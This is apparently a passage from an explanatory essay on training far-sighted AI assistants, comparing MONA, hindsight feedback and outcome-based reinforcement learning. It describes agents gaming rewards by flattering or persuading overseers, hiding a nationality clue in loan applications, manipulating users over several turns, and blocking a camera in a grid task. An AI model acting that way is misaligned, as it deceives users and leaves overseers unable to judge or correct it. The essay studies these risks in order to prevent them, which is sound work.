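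They therefore warn against hindsight feedback of the kind Liang and colleagues used. But the loan simulator took the agent's own words as input, while the shopping simulator didn't need them. Hindsight feedback should be safer when the result is a fact about a product than when it is the opinion of someone the assistant has been talking to.

Consulting better forecasters has a similar risk. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent asks a prediction market how well each rewritten application will work. The traders might notice the hidden clue about nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

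### Flattering the overseer

MONA does nothing about sycophancy within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. The agent gains from anything that immediately raises its approval score, including convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well. If the promise of an easy job search convinces the overseer too, it earns the same 2 points as the candid reply and wins 10 to 9. Letting the agent explain its choice can help the overseer judge it, but also gives the agent another chance to persuade the overseer.

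Having someone other than the user as the overseer helps, but persuasive replies can mislead outside raters too, as they did in the misconception experiment by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. MONA protects only against manipulation that plays out over several turns. For example, training doesn't reward the assistant for spending five turns winning the overseer's trust so that its sixth reply gets a better score.

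Standard RLHF already comes close to MONA when raters think about consequences. Most of the sycophancy measured in chat assistants arose under roughly this kind of training. MONA would therefore do more to prevent a new problem as developers lengthen the horizon than to fix the existing sycophancy.

### How far should the judge and the training look ahead?

Proposals for far-sighted assistants differ in what the judge knows about the future and in how many turns share the credit.

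| What the judge goes by | Training credits one reply | Training also credits earlier replies for later scores |
|---|---|---|
| The reply itself | Ordinary ratings, which can reward empty promises | Per-turn ratings added up, which can reward making the user less critical |
| A forecast of its effects | MONA, which depends on an overseer who can be wrong or flattered | Forecasts added up, which can count the same benefit twice |
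| What happened afterwards | Hindsight ratings, which may come from a person the advice has changed | Ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes, which can discover both the best strategies and the worst |

Giving the judge more information and training over a longer horizon carry different risks. A better-informed judge can recognise bad advice, but may also be swayed by results that the assistant has found a way to influence. With a longer horizon, the assistant can learn useful sequences of replies that nobody thought of, such as asking a question that leads to better advice, but it can also learn sequences that earn reward by changing the user. It can learn to change users only if its training conversations include real or simulated people who change in that way. A simulated user with fixed opinions would therefore hide the problem during training.

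Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that adds up rewards over a few steps and leaves everything beyond them to the overseer. In the grid, a range of horizons let the agent finish the task but were too short for it to learn to block the camera, even when the overseer's forecasts were quite poor. This range existed because the trick took more steps than the honest solution. In a conversation, a remark that turns someone against their friends may take no longer than a useful question about their savings, so there may be no such range.
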